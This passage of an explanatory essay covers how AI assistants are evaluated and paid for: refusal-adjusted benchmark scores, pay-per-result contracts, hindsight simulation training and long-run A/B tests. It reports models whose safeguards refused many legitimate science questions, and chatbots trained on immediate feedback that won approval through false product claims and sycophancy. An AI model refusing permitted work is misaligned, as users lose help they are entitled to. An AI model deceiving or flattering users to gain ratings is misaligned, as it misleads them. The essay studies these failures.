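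Readers still need to know what the tester counted as failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a test of graduate-level science in which Fable 5 scored 93%, or 56% if refusals counted as wrong answers, because its safeguards had blocked many questions. The lower score is more relevant to a chemist who needs answers, and the higher one to someone asking how much the model knows.

### Payment by result and refunds

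Sellers who are paid only for good results bear more of the risk of failure, whereas the usual pricing gives sellers a reason to cut quality. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (2024) points out that a firm paid a fixed price per token can raise its profit by secretly using a cheaper model. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) adds that per-token prices reward wordiness, while flat subscriptions reward skimping on quality.

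Customer service already has alternatives. TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works* reports that Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation its AI agent resolves and nothing for the rest. OpenAI has reportedly begun offering similar terms to some of its largest customers.

If each attempt costs a seller 60 cents, the seller must charge at least 67 cents per success to break even when the product succeeds 90% of the time, and $1.20 when it succeeds half the time. Buyers can then get some idea of the product's reliability from its price before they try it.

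However, payment by result can also reward a good first impression if the contract defines success poorly. Intercom also counts a conversation as resolved when the customer stops asking for help, and a customer who gets a wrong but convincing answer may stop asking. Zendesk, another customer service company, bills only for resolutions that an AI model confirms within 72 hours, which still misses mistakes that surface later.

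Contracts work better when a delayed error leaves a clear record. The consultancy Bain gives the example of Riskified, which approves online orders and guarantees them against chargebacks, payments that banks reverse after a dispute. Riskified loses money when it approves a bad order, even if the dispute comes weeks later. Bain thinks most work outside customer service doesn't suit payment by result. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* notes that a company may also struggle to tell whether its savings came from the AI or its own efforts.

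Checking results costs money, and an inaccurate check can penalise a good seller. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) considers contracts in which the buyer uses the result of one check to decide whether to pay for a closer one. Leaving at the first failure can also work against the buyer. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) examines contracts that pay for performance but let the buyer leave at any time. If the buyer always leaves after a failure, the payment due at that point is zero, so the seller gains nothing by running a better and more expensive model.

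Small buyers may be unable to choose their terms. *Teaming Up with AI* warns that if a few sellers dominate the market, only powerful customers may be able to negotiate payment by results.

A refund guarantee could help customers even if trials stay short. Sellers have a reason to avoid longer trials, since the software company described earlier earned most from its 7-day version. They could instead refund three months' payments to anyone who finds a serious error after subscribing. On a $20 monthly subscription, the refund would be $60, so the guarantee would cost $3 per customer if 5% claimed and $15 if 25% did. It would therefore be cheaper for a reliable seller to offer. But customers who never discover an error would never claim, and $60 may be small compared with the harm from bad advice.

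### Training with hindsight

Developers can use delayed ratings to change the model itself. Liang and colleagues trained the better shopping assistant this way, using a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*). A larger AI model played a customer who asked two shops' chatbots about three products, whose features only the chatbots could see. In ordinary training on feedback, the customer chose the better chatbot straight after the conversations, while in hindsight training the customer first decided what to buy and learned whether it met the requirement. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice.

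They also scored the real value of each decision. A product without the required feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable one. In one version of the experiment, immediate feedback produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average value of −0.71. With hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and value was 0.18.

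The method works because a chatbot can influence what a customer expects from a purchase, but not the simulated result. A chatbot that falsely claims a television has 8K resolution wins approval before the purchase but loses it afterwards. Hindsight training also helped outside shopping. One model scored 0.44 on a published test of hallucination before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after hindsight training.

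However, the simulation was easy because the computer already held the right answer. Simulating the effects of back-pain exercises or a contract clause would require a model to predict them, and training on those predictions would build the model's mistakes into the assistant. The experiments also used small models that are now outdated.

Customers also learn little in hindsight about the options they passed over. In one case, an assistant trained this way recommended a $950 dishwasher as the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 model had them too. The purchase met the customer's requirement, so they had no reason to complain.

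*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) uses a simulated business to separate good decisions from good luck. The researchers restore the business to the same morning and let the model continue from it four times, with the same history and the same future chance events, so any difference in profit must come from the model's decisions. Developers cannot rerun events this way with real customers.

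### Long-run measures in A/B tests

Developers can observe real consequences by running A/B tests for longer. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) collected the views of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. The experts' tests typically last between three days and three months, and most agreed that a change with a good early effect rarely has a bad one later. At Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months in 95% of experiments. *PROXIMA* (2026) reports that 79% of the launches recommended by early predictions were right by the later measure, so about one in five was wrong.

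The experts named changes to content quality as one of the main exceptions.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality measures, including those against clickbait, for one group | More activity on most measures after a month | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook limited notifications to relevant ones | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
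| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Bing deliberately made search results less relevant | Users made more effort to refine their searches | Users came back less often |

If a developer makes its model more careful, use could likewise fall before people come to value the change. A two-week test would then lead the developer to cancel the improvement.

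Developers often use an early measure to predict a later one, such as this month's use to predict next year's retention. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) explains how a change can improve the early measure while making the later one worse. Suppose half of a service's subscribers are committed, with 95% staying for the year, and half are wavering, with 50% staying. A change to the service raises monthly use by two hours per committed subscriber but doesn't affect their retention. It lowers use by half an hour per wavering subscriber, and their retention falls to 45%. Average use rises by 45 minutes, while overall retention drops from 72.5% to 70%.

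Early measures that stand in for later ones are also easy to game. Sigerson and colleagues report one expert's example of a company that finds a link between use after seven days and use after sixty, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Seven-day use rises but no longer predicts use after sixty days.

Even retention is only an indirect measure of whether an assistant helps people. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports an A/B test in which a new version of an AI assistant raised seven-day retention by 2.6 percentage points. Users agreed with it more and showed more appreciation, but there was no significant change in how often they gained insight or how often the assistant caused a problem. OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction has a similar weakness, since users in the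 three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues kept liking the sycophantic AI.

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few can show which early measures to trust. Such experiments are expensive, and a new AI model may replace the one under test before the results arrive. A developer could instead test a training policy across several releases. For example, it could give a small random group of users models trained with less weight on thumbs-up ratings, then compare how often their work and other users' work needs correcting a year later.
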